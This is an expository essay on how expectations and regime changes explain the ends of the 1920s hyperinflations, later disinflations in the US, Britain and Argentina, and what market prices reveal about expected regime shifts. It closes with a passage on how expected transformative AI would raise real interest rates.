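A government with a fixed deficit to cover will drift into something close to this policy. If people come to expect higher inflation, they hold less money. The government must then issue notes faster to buy the same goods, and the extra notes produce the inflation people expected. Consistent with this, Sargent and Wallace found in Cagan's data that past inflation helped predict money growth, while past money growth added little to forecasts of inflation.

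In such a regime, adaptive and rational forecasters make the same forecasts only as long as the government keeps paying its bills with new money.

Direct tests of the two hypotheses have not settled much. Beladi, Choudhary and Parai (1993), in *Rational and Adaptive Expectations in the Present Value Model of Hyperinflation*, found the German data consistent with adaptive expectations, the Hungarian data with rational expectations and the Polish data with neither. The German sample ends in August 1923, the Hungarian in February 1924 and the Polish in January 1924, each at or before the last month of the hyperinflation. To see adaptive and rational forecasters diverge, one has to look at what happened after these samples end.

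### Four endings

Sargent's 1982 study of the endings does this for Austria, Hungary, Poland and Germany, with Czechoslovakia as a comparison.

Austria's hyperinflation was the first to end. Prices rose 134% in August 1922, the worst month. Late that month the crown suddenly stopped falling on the foreign exchanges, and retail prices peaked in September and then fell. The government had been negotiating with the League of Nations, and in October it signed protocols in Geneva that brought an international loan of 650 million gold crowns. In return it promised to balance its budget within two years, accepted a commissioner to supervise its spending and agreed to dismiss tens of thousands of state employees. A new central bank opened in January 1923, with a charter that let it lend to the government only against gold or foreign assets. From August 1922 to December 1924 the quantity of banknotes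 rose more than sixfold, but there was hardly any inflation after the first weeks.

Hungary followed the same pattern eighteen months later. Prices rose by more than half in February 1924, and the inflation ended in March, the same month as a second League of Nations plan. The plan included a loan of 250 million gold crowns, a supervised budget and a central bank, which opened in June and was under a similar ban on unsecured lending to the state. By January 1925 the central bank's notes and deposits had roughly tripled.

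Poland stabilised without a League plan. Władysław Grabski, the prime minister and finance minister, obtained emergency powers in January 1924 and used them to raise taxes, and prices stopped rising within weeks. The Bank of Poland opened in April with a new currency, the zloty, and a low ceiling on loans to the government. The note issue tripled during the year. The stabilisation was the least secure of the four. The zloty lost more than a third of its value from the middle of 1925, and the authorities had to stabilise it again in 1926.

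In Germany, a decree of October 1923 set up the Rentenbank to issue a new currency, the rentenmark. It capped the total issue at 3.2 billion and loans to the government at 1.2 billion. In mid-November the Reichsbank, the central bank, stopped buying government debt. The government cut its staff by a quarter and balanced its budget by January. The Rentenbank's refusal to give the government more credit in December is perhaps the best single piece of evidence that the rule had changed, and not only the currency. In the six weeks after the reform, the Reichsbank's note issue grew more than fivefold and the public took up rentenmarks worth twice as much, though some of this replaced emergency money that towns and companies had printed.

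Czechoslovakia was another successor state of the Austro-Hungarian empire and inherited the same currency. In early 1919 its finance minister, Alois Rašín, had the notes on its territory stamped and some of them withdrawn, and parliament set a legal limit on issuing unbacked notes. The government taxed and borrowed instead of printing money. Prices rose at first, but during 1922 they fell by about two fifths while Austria's soared.

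Sargent drew two conclusions against the adaptive view. First, inflation does not simply follow the quantity of paper money, since notes multiplied after prices had stopped rising. He explained this by the change in what backed the notes. Before the reforms, the central banks had issued them against government debt that no future taxes would repay, and afterwards they issued them against gold, foreign assets and sound commercial loans. People understood the difference and were willing to hold more money. Second, ending the inflations cost far less output than the adaptive view implied. American economists of the time, whose models gave inflation a momentum of its own, estimated that each percentage point of disinflation would cost $220 billion in lost output. If expectations in Central Europe had been that slow to adjust, ending an inflation of hundreds of per cent should have wrecked the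 economy, but Sargent found no losses on that scale.

The first argument is less decisive than it sounds, because adaptive forecasters will also hold more money once prices are stable. Suppose people expect inflation at a logarithmic rate of 0.5 a month (65%) and prices then stop rising. With the German α and β, their real balances will grow by a factor of 1.6 in the first month and 6.7 in the first six. If they believe in the reform at once, their real balances will grow 15-fold almost immediately. Growth in the note issue therefore fits either rule, and only its speed distinguishes them. The speed of growth in Germany favours Sargent's view. So does the Austrian crown, which steadied on news of negotiations, before there was a signed protocol, a loan or a central bank, and well before anybody had a run of low inflation figures to extrapolate from.

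### Unemployment after the reforms

Sargent's second argument has held up less well. By his own figures, the number of Austrians on state unemployment benefit rose from 8,700 in December 1921 to 83,000 a year later and 167,000 in March 1923, before falling to 76,000 in November. He replied that nobody could say how much of this was due to stabilisation, since unemployment had begun to climb before it and the country had lost most of its old markets. In Poland unemployment jumped as soon as prices stopped rising. The Hungarian figures begin only after the reform. Unemployment there was no higher just afterwards than a year or two later, but Sargent conceded that this would also be true if the damage had been so lasting that no recovery came. Elmus Wicker re-examined the three countries in 1986 and concluded that unemployment was much more serious than Sargent had allowed.

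For Germany, Sargent could point to output per head, which rose from 54% of its 1913 level in 1923 to 77% in 1924 and 90% in 1925. But the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, the industrial heartland, had lowered output in 1923, which made the recovery look stronger. Garber (1981) raised a better objection in *Transition from Inflation to Price Stability*, arguing that Sargent stopped looking too early. The costs arrived about a year and a half after the reform, in what Germans called the rationalisation period. Unemployment among trade-union members averaged about 7% in 1925 and 18% in 1926.

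Garber traced the delay to the government's use of much of its seigniorage to subsidise heavy industry. One sign of this is the ratio of wholesale prices, which are weighted towards investment goods, to the cost of living. The ratio rose from 0.94 in early 1921, when prices were steady, to 1.98 in November 1922, and was back at 0.85 in the month of the reform. Industry had built plant to suit relative prices that suddenly disappeared. Between 1923 and 1924, firms making capital goods shed about 120,000 workers while consumer industries took on about 550,000, and Garber thought the adjustment was still going on when the Great Depression began.

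Garber's evidence counts against Sargent's optimism about costs, but it doesn't support the adaptive rule. He argued that people fully believed in the stable mark well before the factories closed, so slow expectations cannot have caused the closures. A forecaster could foresee the end of the inflation perfectly and still badly misjudge output by assuming that nothing else would change. Garber concluded that correctly recognising a new regime "is not sufficient to prevent large transitional costs".

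### Failed reforms and a rival history

Governments had tried to stop inflation before. From February to April 1923 the Reichsbank spent its gold and foreign currency to hold up the mark. This worked for a while, and wholesale prices fell by an eighth in March. By May they were rising by more than 50% a month, because the government was still printing money to pay striking workers in the Ruhr. In Hungary the finance minister Roland Hegedüs managed to push up the currency in early 1921, but it later collapsed. Yugoslavia froze prices in August 1993, five months before the reform that worked.

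These failures make it harder to use the idea of a regime change for forecasting. If historians call a reform a change of regime only when it succeeds, the idea can explain any outcome afterwards but cannot predict one. Sargent's defence would be that, in each failure, people could see at the time that the government needed as much new money as ever. In March 1923 a German with access to the budget could have predicted that the lull would not last, while someone looking only at the price index could have thought that it might. The budget is a less reliable guide to which reforms will succeed. Austria's was still in deficit when the crown steadied, so people there were relying on promises, and earlier promises had been worthless.

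The economist Marshall Steinbaum thinks Sargent identified the wrong regime. In a critique that Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* quoted at length in 2015, he argues that the four hyperinflations were really one, caused by the peace treaties. The treaties stripped the defeated countries of territory and industry, then demanded reparations that no tax system could raise. In his account, inflation ended when the League of Nations and the Allies dropped the worst of these demands. That would make Czechoslovakia a poor control, because it inherited the richest part of the old empire and never had to pay reparations. Steinbaum also objects to drawing lessons about ordinary inflation from states that nearly collapsed.

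Brad DeLong, who posted the extracts, accepted most of this but defended Sargent on one point. He argued that lifting the reparations made a stable currency possible, but that hyperinflation could have continued until someone ended the treasury's control over printing money. The German dates support DeLong, since the mark was stable by December 1923 and the Allies did not reschedule reparations until the Dawes Plan of 1924. Poland is also a problem for the single-cause story, because Grabski resolved to "carry out the currency reform on our own strength", without foreign loans, according to the historian Harold James. But James traces all of these inflations to the fiscal strain left by war mobilisation, which is closer to Steinbaum's starting point than to a story about stubborn central bankers. It is also fairly close to the starting point of Sargent, who treated a currency as a claim on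 future taxes.

For forecasters, the dispute mostly supports Sargent's own warning that regimes are hard to identify, even with open archives and decades of hindsight. Steinbaum's other complaint, about ordinary inflation, is stronger. By late 1923 German shops were setting prices by the dollar, and few people had wages or loans fixed in paper marks for long periods. Under those conditions inflation can easily stop quickly, whatever people expect.

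### People who change their rule

In Latin America in the 1980s, by contrast, hyperinflations kept coming back. Marcet and Nicolini (2003), in *Recurrent Hyperinflations and Learning*, try to explain why, using a model in which people's expectations are neither fully adaptive nor fully rational. Their 2001 draft lists four facts about Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil and Peru. Long spells of moderate inflation alternated with short explosions. Fixing the exchange rate stopped the explosions, but usually not for good. Within a country, inflation had little to do with current seigniorage. In Argentina, for example, seigniorage stayed between 2% and 8% of national income while inflation ranged from almost nothing to 300% a quarter. But only countries with high average seigniorage had hyperinflations.

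The people in the model forecast inflation from past inflation, and the weight they put on the latest figure depends on how accurate their recent forecasts have been. While their errors are small, they use a plain average of past inflation, so the weight on the latest month shrinks as the average covers more months. When inflation misses the forecast by more than 10%, they switch to a fixed weight, such as 0.2, as in the ordinary adaptive rule. Switching eases the trade-off between adapting quickly and keeping forecasts steady that comes with any single fixed weight λ.

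In the model, the government prints money to cover a deficit that varies randomly around an average. When people expect more inflation they hold less money, so the same deficit causes more inflation. The table shows this effect, calculated from the model's equation, for average deficits equal to 19% and 22% of the money people would hold if they expected stable prices. The calculation leaves out the random variation and assumes that expectations have been steady.

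| Monthly inflation people expect | Actual inflation, deficit of 19% | Actual inflation, deficit of 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 43% |
| 60% | 48% | 58% |
| 75% | 63% | 79% |
| 100% | 139% | 196% |

The model accounts for all four facts. With the larger deficit, inflation normally settles at about 48% a month. If people expect 60%, actual inflation is 58% and they lower their expectations. If a few bad months lead them to expect 75%, inflation is 79%, so they raise their expectations and inflation rises further, although the deficit has not changed. The tipping point is at about 69%, only 21 points above the normal rate. With the smaller deficit, the normal rate is 33% and the tipping point is 88%, so it takes a much worse run of months to set off a hyperinflation. The government in the model ends each hyperinflation by pegging the exchange rate until expectations have come down. If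 it does not also cut the deficit, inflation returns to a normal rate close to the tipping point.

The model does worse with rational expectations. In a version with fully rational people, the threat of a peg alone rules out hyperinflation, so it should never have happened in countries where the threat was credible. In the version where rational people can get caught up in a speculative bubble, a country with higher seigniorage has lower inflation in the long run, the opposite of the actual pattern.

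If a theorist can pick any learning rule, the model might explain anything, so Marcet and Nicolini require theirs to pass a test they call internal consistency. Over ten years, the weight that people use must forecast almost as well as any other weight would in the economy that results from their using it. At the smaller deficit, only weights of 0 and 0.1 pass, and the chance of a hyperinflation in ten years is zero. At the larger deficit, higher weights pass too, because hyperinflations are common enough that reacting quickly improves forecasts, and quick reactions make hyperinflations more likely. The simulated chance of at least one in ten years is then 97%. So the learning rule changes with government policy, as Lucas said it should. The test does not cover the 10% threshold, and the model assumes that the government never runs out of foreign currency to defend its peg.

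A forecaster of AI progress could borrow the rule, averaging over many years while errors are small and shortening the window after a large miss. No one in this literature proposes that, and the internal-consistency test would not justify it. Giving recent data more weight works in the model because hyperinflations recur and people have learned from earlier ones how far to react, but nobody has seen AI research automated before.

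The model also weakens one of Sargent's inferences. People in the model form expectations only from past prices, yet inflation stops as soon as the government pegs the exchange rate, because the peg fixes prices directly. Austria, Hungary, Poland and Germany all fixed their currencies against gold or a foreign currency, so the abrupt end of inflation there does not prove that people foresaw it. The rush back into money and the timing of the Austrian recovery are better evidence. The model cannot reproduce that timing, because people in it don't respond to an announcement until it affects prices. Marcet and Nicolini (2005) later compared a learning model with a rational-expectations model in which money growth switches between regimes, and both accounted very well for money and prices. Because data on money and prices cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, economists have turned to forward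 exchange rates for a more direct record of what people expected.

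## Disinflations and surveys of expected inflation

Surveys are an even more direct record of expectations, because respondents state their forecasts. Nobody ran one in Germany in 1923, but by the late 1970s economists were regularly collecting forecasts of inflation, so we can compare what people expected with what happened in the disinflations since then.

### The United States under Volcker

Inflation was 9% when Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979. It peaked at 11% in early 1980 and had fallen to 4% by the end of 1983 (Goodfriend and King, 2005, *The Incredible Volcker Disinflation*). Unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982, the highest rate since before the Second World War.

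The Federal Reserve needed two attempts to bring down inflation. In October 1979 Volcker announced a break with past policy, and the main short-term interest rate rose about six points by April. Output shrank at an annual rate of nearly 9% in the second quarter of 1980, partly because of new credit controls, and the Federal Reserve cut the rate to slightly below where it had started. It raised the rate again in late 1980, to 20% by early 1981, and kept it roughly ten points above inflation until mid-1982.

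*Imperfect Credibility and Inflation Persistence* (Erceg and Levin, 2001) compares these events with the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Expected inflation for the year ahead kept rising for nine months after the October announcement. It began to fall in late 1980, a few months before inflation did, and stayed below current inflation throughout the next year. Even so, inflation fell much faster than the forecasters predicted. Their forecasts were too high by an average of more than 1.5 percentage points from 1981 to 1985, and forecasts for the next five or ten years fell even more slowly.

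Neither of the simple rules fits this record. Adaptive forecasters would have waited for inflation to fall before lowering their forecasts, and forecasters who knew the new policy would not have erred in the same direction for five years. *Inflation Expectations, Credibility and Paul Volcker*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear, argues for plain extrapolation because a crude forecast from past inflation matched answers to the Livingston survey of economists better than versions that allowed for regime shifts. But that test looks only six months ahead, where a lasting change of policy matters least, and it combines the failed first attempt at disinflation with the second.

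### Learning about a hidden target

Erceg and Levin explain the errors while keeping rational expectations. In their model the central bank sets interest rates to steer inflation towards a target. People can work out the current target from interest rates, but not how much of any change in it will last. A lower target might be permanent, or it might be a temporary tightening like the one that ended in 1980.

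This is Muth's random walk with noise again, so rational people follow the adaptive rule, but they apply it to the central bank's behaviour rather than to past inflation. Their forecasts can therefore fall before inflation does.

Erceg and Levin set the fraction λ to 0.13 a quarter because that value best fitted the surveys. At that rate, people recognise about 43% of a change in the target after one year and 67% after two. By Muth's formula, 0.13 is the right fraction if lasting changes in a typical quarter are about a seventh as large as passing ones.

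They then cut the model's inflation target from 10% to 4%. If everybody knows the new target, inflation reaches it within a year, and output dips and quickly rebounds. If people have to learn it, only half of the fall in inflation happens in the first year, when output is about 4% below potential. In total, the economy loses 1.6% of a year's output for each point of inflation removed, compared with 1.7% in the actual data. This match is better evidence for the model than its fit to the forecasts, because 0.13 was chosen to produce that fit.

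The model doesn't explain why the fraction was 0.13 and not, say, 0.4. Erceg and Levin point to history. The Federal Reserve had tolerated rising inflation for a decade, abandoned its first attempt at disinflation, and never announced an inflation target, and Congress was pressing it to relent as the recession deepened. Forecasters knew all this at the time, so their doubts were reasonable.

Erceg and Levin also cite estimates of how far inflation in one period carries over to the next. The 95% confidence interval is 0.94 to 1.05 for 1960–79, and 0.50 to 0.86 for 1982–99. The carryover apparently depended on policy, as Lucas would have predicted, and an estimate made in the 1970s would have been too high for the 1990s.

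### Doubt as a cause of recession

Goodfriend and King put all the blame on disbelief. Their model has one main equation:

inflation now = inflation expected next quarter + h × output gap

The output gap is the difference between output and the economy's normal capacity, and h is a small positive number. Firms that expect high inflation raise their prices now, so the central bank can hold inflation below what they expect only by weakening demand. In the model, inflation falls from 10% to 4% over ten quarters. The public thinks the central bank may give up at any time, which would return inflation to 10% permanently. The public gives the policy no chance of success in the first year, and its confidence then rises steadily over the next three. The table shows the results.

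| Quarter | Inflation | Public's estimate of the chance of success | Inflation expected next quarter | h × output gap | h × output gap if everyone believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 10 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 0% | 10 | −2.4 | +0.6 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 33% | 8.2 | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| 12 | 4 | 67% | 6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 16 | 4 | 100% | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The recession is deepest after about two years and outlasts the disinflation, because some doubt remains after inflation has reached 4%. If everybody had believed in the policy from the start, there would have been a small boom.

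Goodfriend and King assume the path of beliefs, so their model shows that doubts this large would have been enough to cause a recession like the actual one, but not that the public had such doubts. Their evidence that it did comes from transcripts of the Federal Reserve's policy committee and from bond yields. The committee's members thought the public was deeply sceptical and worried that people would expect the Fed to reverse course, and bond yields rose while inflation was falling.

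### The sacrifice ratio

The sacrifice ratio of a disinflation is the output lost, as a percentage of one year's output, for each percentage point of inflation removed. In 1978 Arthur Okun surveyed six statistical models of the American economy and found an average ratio of 10, with a range from 6 to 18. Goodfriend and King point out that, at those ratios, Volcker's six-point reduction in inflation should have led to a loss of between 36% and 108% of a year's output. The actual loss was about 20%. The models, which were fitted to the old regime, greatly overestimated the loss, although it was still the largest in any American recession between the Second World War and 2005.

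*What Determines the Sacrifice Ratio?* (Ball, 1994) calculates the sacrifice ratio for 28 disinflations in nine rich countries from quarterly data, and for 65 in nineteen countries from annual data. An episode begins at a peak in smoothed inflation and ends at a trough at least two percentage points lower (1.5 in the annual data). Ball draws a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, from output at the inflation peak to output a year after the trough, and counts the shortfall below that line as the loss. The average ratio was 1.4 in the quarterly data and 0.8 in the annual data. All but one of the 28 quarterly episodes had an output loss.

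Ball estimates a sacrifice ratio of 1.8 for the Volcker disinflation. Other economists' estimates range from 1.4 to 4.2, depending on how they measure inflation and what level of output they treat as normal. Ball's method assumes that output is back on trend a year after inflation stops falling, so it can't measure a permanent loss of output.

Ball's main finding is that faster disinflations lose less output per point of inflation removed. He estimates a sacrifice ratio of 0.7 when inflation falls five points over five quarters, and 1.8 when the same fall takes twenty quarters. Sargent's theory predicts this, but speed explains only about a fifth of the variation in the ratio between the quarterly episodes. A fall in oil prices would also make a disinflation look faster and less damaging to output. Ball checked for this in several ways and found no sign of it, although one check left the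 effect of speed statistically insignificant in the quarterly data.

Long wage contracts are a separate reason for slow adjustment, because a worker who fully believes in the new policy may still be in the second year of a contract signed under the old one. In the annual data, the fitted ratio is 1.3 where wage agreements last three years and 0.6 where they last a year or less, a difference of borderline significance. Stanley Fischer's *Contracts, Credibility, and Disinflation* (1984) concludes that an economy with long contracts cannot disinflate immediately without losing output.

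### Explanation or label

Credibility is the degree to which people believe that an announced policy will be carried out and last. The concept can mislead forecasters, because it can't explain why inflation fell with little loss of output if that outcome is the only evidence for it. In Erceg and Levin's model, credibility is a number fitted to survey forecasts of inflation, and in Goodfriend and King's it is a path that the modellers chose.

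In his 2022 essay *Rational Expectations and Volcker's Disinflation*, Sargent points out that in a standard rational-expectations model, the public forecasts policy with the same probabilities that policymakers use, so a central bank never needs to "acquire credibility". He allows an exception for models in which the public is unsure what type of policymaker it faces, and Erceg and Levin's model is close to these. Goodfriend and King had to abandon rational expectations in their account, and Sargent thinks they had good reasons. He also recalls that at a Federal Reserve meeting in 1976, a governor asked him what he thought the Fed's policy rule was. He answered "I can't tell," which suggests that the public could not identify the old rule either and so was unlikely to recognise a new one at once.

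The policymakers were learning as well. QuantEcon's *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation* gives two accounts of why they changed course. In one, academic economists persuaded them that inflation does not lastingly reduce unemployment. In the other, they kept re-estimating the Phillips curve by the methods Lucas had criticised, until the estimates implied that they should lower inflation. Sargent describes a version, from his work with Timothy Cogley, in which the data of the 1970s already favoured a model where disinflation would raise unemployment only a little. A model with less support predicted disaster, and policymakers' fear of that outcome delayed disinflation for years. Forecasting the change of regime would have required forecasting when that fear would subside.

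Credibility counts as an explanation only if somebody judges it before the outcome is known, using evidence other than the speed of the disinflation. Economists have done this at least twice, for Britain in 1981 and for the United States in 2022.

### Poincaré and Thatcher

*Stopping Moderate Inflations* (Sargent, 1981) compared Margaret Thatcher's plan to reduce British inflation gradually with the sudden stabilisation of the French franc under Raymond Poincaré in 1926. The economist Brad DeLong recalls in Equitable Growth that Sargent wrote the paper after Stanley Fischer objected to drawing lessons from hyperinflations. France was a better comparison because it had a functioning state and presumably ordinary contracts.

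Between June and July 1926, French wholesale prices rose at an annual rate of 346%. France had gone through seven premiers in two years. Poincaré took office in late July, and within about a week parliament agreed to a large tax increase. The franc recovered immediately, and France was back on the gold standard in 1928. In Sargent's account, the French saw that the government would balance its budget from then on and adjusted their expectations at once. Thatcher, by contrast, promised to slow the growth of the money supply gradually, and Sargent thought her government's deficits made this hard to believe. *Stopping Moderate Inflations* argues that she could have foreseen trouble from either of the main theories of inflation, the momentum view or rational expectations.

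The French half of the comparison is shaky. Makinen and Woodward, in *Some Neglected Monetary Aspects of the Poincare Stabilization of 1926*, point out that the budget deficit had fallen from 43% of spending in 1920 to about 4% in 1925, and they think the budget would probably have balanced in 1926 without Poincaré. They blame the way the Treasury borrowed, selling short-term bills at interest rates that it changed only twice between 1919 and mid-July 1926. Whenever the rates were too low to attract buyers, holders did not renew their bills, and the Bank of France had to print money to repay them. On this view, Poincaré's decisive reform was creating a fund with its own tax revenue to pay market rates on the debt and retire it.

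But Makinen and Woodward admit that the fund did not yet exist when the franc began to recover, and they credit much of the recovery to government purchases of francs. Poincaré's reputation doesn't explain the recovery any better, because the franc had lost almost 40% of its value in five months during his previous term. So economists agree that there was a change of regime in France and that it worked quickly, but they disagree about what it was. Without a survey from 1926, we also can't tell whether the public's forecasts moved before the franc did.

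In Britain, inflation fell quickly, from 20% in mid-1980 to about 5% by mid-1983. According to Erceg and Levin, forecasters missed this fall as badly as American forecasters had missed Volcker's disinflation. The government had also tightened its budget in 1981, in the depths of a recession. Needham argues in *The 1981 Budget* that one neglected motive was to restore the credibility of monetary policy, so Thatcher's policy had by then moved some way towards Sargent's advice.

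The British disinflation looks mild or severe depending on the measure. Ball's sacrifice ratio for 1980–83 is only 0.29, while Erceg and Levin's is 1.4. Ball's method assumes that output was back to normal by late 1984, so it probably misses much of the damage. Buiter (1983) thought that unemployment had peaked that year, but it stayed above 11% until 1986. Sargent warned, before most of the job losses, that Thatcher's task would be hard, and judged by unemployment his warning looks right. But the momentum theory also predicted high unemployment after a disinflation, so the British case doesn't show that disbelief was the cause.

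### The American disinflation of 2022 and 2023

American consumer prices in June 2022 were 9.1% higher than a year earlier. That month Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, said that containing inflation would take two years of 7.5% unemployment or one year of 10%. Unemployment was 3.6% at the time.

Bullard (2022), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, argued the opposite on 2 August in *Reflections on the Disinflationary Methods of Poincaré and Thatcher*. He began with the calculation behind the pessimistic view. Two recent estimates of the slope of the Phillips curve were −0.03 and −1/3 points of inflation per point of unemployment. Lowering inflation by five points through unemployment alone would take 15 extra points of unemployment with the steeper slope and 167, more than the whole labour force, with the flatter one.

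Bullard called this a mechanical calculation that left out expectations. In modern versions of the Phillips curve, a one-point fall in expected inflation lowers actual inflation by about one point, whatever happens to unemployment. He thought people would expect inflation to fall, because since Volcker's time central banks had adopted explicit targets and built up a record of trying to meet them. Professional forecasts for the year ahead had risen but were still below 4%, and market measures of expected inflation were lower for later years than for the next one or two. He concluded that the disinflation would probably resemble Poincaré's more than Volcker's, and that a soft landing was feasible if policymakers carried out the change of regime well.

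By December 2023 inflation was 3.4% and unemployment was 3.7%, and unemployment had not gone above 4% in between. The forecasts based on the Phillips curve were badly wrong.

Bullard made his forecast in advance and on separate evidence, but it is less clear that he was right for the right reason. He expected the government to return to its earlier mix of monetary and fiscal policy, with less deficit spending, but the federal deficit grew in 2023. Pandemic shortages and high energy prices had also pushed prices up, and inflation would have fallen as these eased, whatever people thought about the Federal Reserve. Someone who believed only that the shock was temporary would have made much the same forecast.

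Comparisons between countries help a little. The economist Adam Posen, quoted in DeLong's *A Few Lessons in Monetary Economics That the World Has Taught Us*, observed in 2024 that inflation had come back towards target on both sides of the Atlantic despite different labour markets and government budgets. These economies all had an independent central bank with a low, public target. They also had the same energy shock, so their similar outcomes prove less than they seem to. Posen's counterexamples of Turkey and India are more useful, because leaders there pressed the central bank to lower interest rates despite rising inflation, with bad results in his view.

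Inflation most likely fell so quickly because long-term expectations had never risen much. In 1981 Americans had to stop expecting high inflation after a decade of it, whereas in 2022 most forecasters still expected low inflation to return, and it did. The same expectation can cause forecast errors when inflation begins to rise, since a forecaster who is sure that it will return to 2% is slow to recognize that it has moved away.

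### Argentina since December 2023

Argentina's policymakers had no such credibility. Javier Milei became president in December 2023, halved the official value of the peso within days and then let it fall by only 2% a month. The government ran a budget surplus from January 2024. Prices rose 25.5% in December 2023, largely because of the devaluation. Monthly inflation then fell to 13.2% in February, 4.2% in May and 2.7% in December 2024.

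The central bank surveys professional forecasters every month. In January 2024 their median forecast for inflation over the year was 227%, an average of 10.4% a month. They lowered it to 189% in March, 146% in May and 127% in July, and the outcome was 118%. Every revision from January to August was downward. Revisions to rational forecasts should average zero, so the forecasters appear to have been extrapolating and catching up a little each month.

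The forecasts can be defended as an example of the peso problem. Suppose the forecasters expected 118% if the programme survived and 400% if it collapsed. Their January forecast then implies a 39% chance of collapse, which isn't absurd given Argentina's record of failed stabilisations. Each month the programme survived would have been a reason to lower the forecast. We can't tell slow learning from sensible caution using the survey, because it reports one central figure and not the probabilities behind it. Either way, an analyst who had watched the budget and the exchange rate would have seen the change sooner than one who watched prices, as in the hyperinflations of the 1920s.

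The last stretch of the disinflation has been much slower. Inflation was a little over 31% in 2025, and the forecasters now expect 31.2% for 2026, according to Asteriscos.Tv's *Los analistas del BCRA estiman que la inflación de noviembre será del* (2026). In early November they expected monthly inflation to stay below 2% in the following months, according to Parise's *Aunque se espera un rebote en el último trimestre, los economistas empeoraron* (2026). A month later they had raised their estimate for November from the 1.7% given in Política Argentina's *Expectativa por el REM* (2026) to 2%. They had also cut their forecast of economic growth in 2026 by more than half, to 0.7%, according to M24Digital's *El mercado proyecta una inflación del 1,8% para octubre* (2026).

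Closing the deficit removed the main reason to print money and ended inflation of 10% or 20% a month. Inflation of about 2% a month has persisted, perhaps because people who remember earlier failures still build price rises into wages and rents. *La expectativa de inflación cae en noviembre y el dato anual puede* (iProfesional, 2026) reports that households surveyed by Di Tella University in November expected inflation of 29.7% a year. That is about 2.2% a month, close to the current rate. They may be extrapolating, or they may have understood the new regime correctly, and both would lead to the same forecast as long as the regime lasts.

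## Market prices as forecasts of regime change

A trader who agrees to buy a currency next month at too high a price loses money, so traders have a reason to look for news about the process behind a price. Survey respondents lose nothing if their forecasts are wrong, but their answers are easier to interpret, because a market price reflects both what traders expect and what they would pay to avoid risk.

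### The peso before 1976

The Mexican government held the peso at 12.5 to the dollar from 1954 until the end of August 1976, then let it float, and it soon fell to about 20 to the dollar. For years before the float, peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits, and traders sold pesos for later delivery at less than the official rate. Because the official rate had not changed for 22 years, anyone who looked only at that rate would have concluded that these traders kept making the same mistake.

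That fall cost holders of pesos about 37% of their money in dollar terms. With a 1% chance of such a fall each month, the average loss was about 0.4% a month, so a peso deposit had to pay roughly 4.5 points a year more than a dollar deposit to break even. A 2% monthly chance of a fall half as large would justify the same premium. A forecaster can use the premium to estimate the probability of a change multiplied by its size, but not its date. With a 1% monthly chance, the average wait is more than eight years.

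### Forward marks and the chance of a reform

Cagan had to assume a rule for how Germans formed their expectations of inflation. In 1977 the economist Jacob Frenkel used a market price instead. Banks in London traded marks for delivery a month ahead at a forward rate, and the gap between that rate and the current exchange rate measures how far traders expected the mark to fall. German prices followed the exchange rate closely by then, so the gap also reflects expected inflation. From early 1921 to August 1923, the forward rate moved roughly one for one with the exchange rate a month later, and Frenkel found little sign of errors that traders could have exploited. Germans also held less money when the gap widened, so Cagan's account of money demand did not depend on the adaptive rule.

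Frenkel's sample ends three months before the reform, so it can't show whether forward rates predicted the reform. The sample also has the peso problem, as William Krasker pointed out in 1980.

Robert Flood and Peter Garber (1980) estimated the probability of reform from the pace of printing. In Cagan's equation with rational expectations, today's price level depends on the money supply people expect in every future month. With the German α of 5.46, each month counts about 85% as much as the one before. If people expect the (logarithmic) growth rate of money to rise by more than 1/α, or 18%, every month forever, the growth outpaces the shrinking weights and no finite price level exists. German shops still quoted prices, so people must have expected the acceleration to stop. Flood and Garber estimated, month by month, the probability that money creation had entered this unsustainable range.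 Their estimate rose as printing accelerated in 1923.

The Reichsbank's note issue grew 2.5-fold in July 1923 and 88-fold in October, so its logarithmic growth rate rose about 70% a month, far above the sustainable limit of 18%. The method uses only what people could see at the time, but its result depends heavily on α. If α were one standard error below Sargent's imprecise estimate, the limit would be 73% a month, and the Reichsbank's printing would fall just within it.

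### Bond yields and the memory of inflation

In mid-1984, American inflation was about 4%, yet ten-year government bonds yielded about 13.5%, three points more than in early 1983. Prices rose by an average of 3.6% a year over the next decade, so anyone who bought then earned nearly 10% a year after inflation. Fear that the Federal Reserve would give up fighting inflation can't explain the whole yield, because even a buyer who was certain that inflation would return to 10% would have expected to earn 3.5% a year after inflation. Tight monetary policy, federal deficits and a premium for risk probably explain part of it. Nobody can separate these causes cleanly, because the United States issued no inflation-linked bonds until 1997. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) attributes most of the fall in interest rates over the 1980s and 1990s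 to falling inflation expectations. If so, bondholders took far longer than the survey forecasters to accept the new regime.

Joseph Gagnon's *Inflation Regimes and Inflation Expectations* argues that people judge which regimes are possible from decades of experience, which may be why long-term bonds carry a higher inflation premium in countries with a long history of high inflation. Suppose two countries both have 2% inflation, but investors in one of them see a 3% chance each year of a lasting return to 15%. Expected inflation over the next ten years is then about two points a year higher in that country, although current data for the two countries are identical. Investors can price in the return of a regime they remember, but they have no memory of transformative AI to draw on.

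### Why transformative AI should raise real interest rates

The real interest rate is what a loan pays after inflation. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, January 2023) argued that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push this rate up. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead by then. When fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, rates rise. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low at the time, so either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly wrong.

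Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), gives the standard formula:

real rate = ρ + g/σ − v/(2σ²)

Here ρ is impatience, which includes the yearly risk of extinction, g is expected growth in consumption, v is the variance of that growth, and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. With σ = 1, ρ = 1% and g = 1%, the rate is 2%. If g rises to 30%, the rate rises to 31%. Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds about one point to the rate.

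If there is a 10% chance that growth next year will be 30% instead of 2%, expected growth rises by 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 points. The one-year rate rises by only about 2.3 points, because money matters more to people in the outcomes where they are poorer. The third term of the formula represents this effect.

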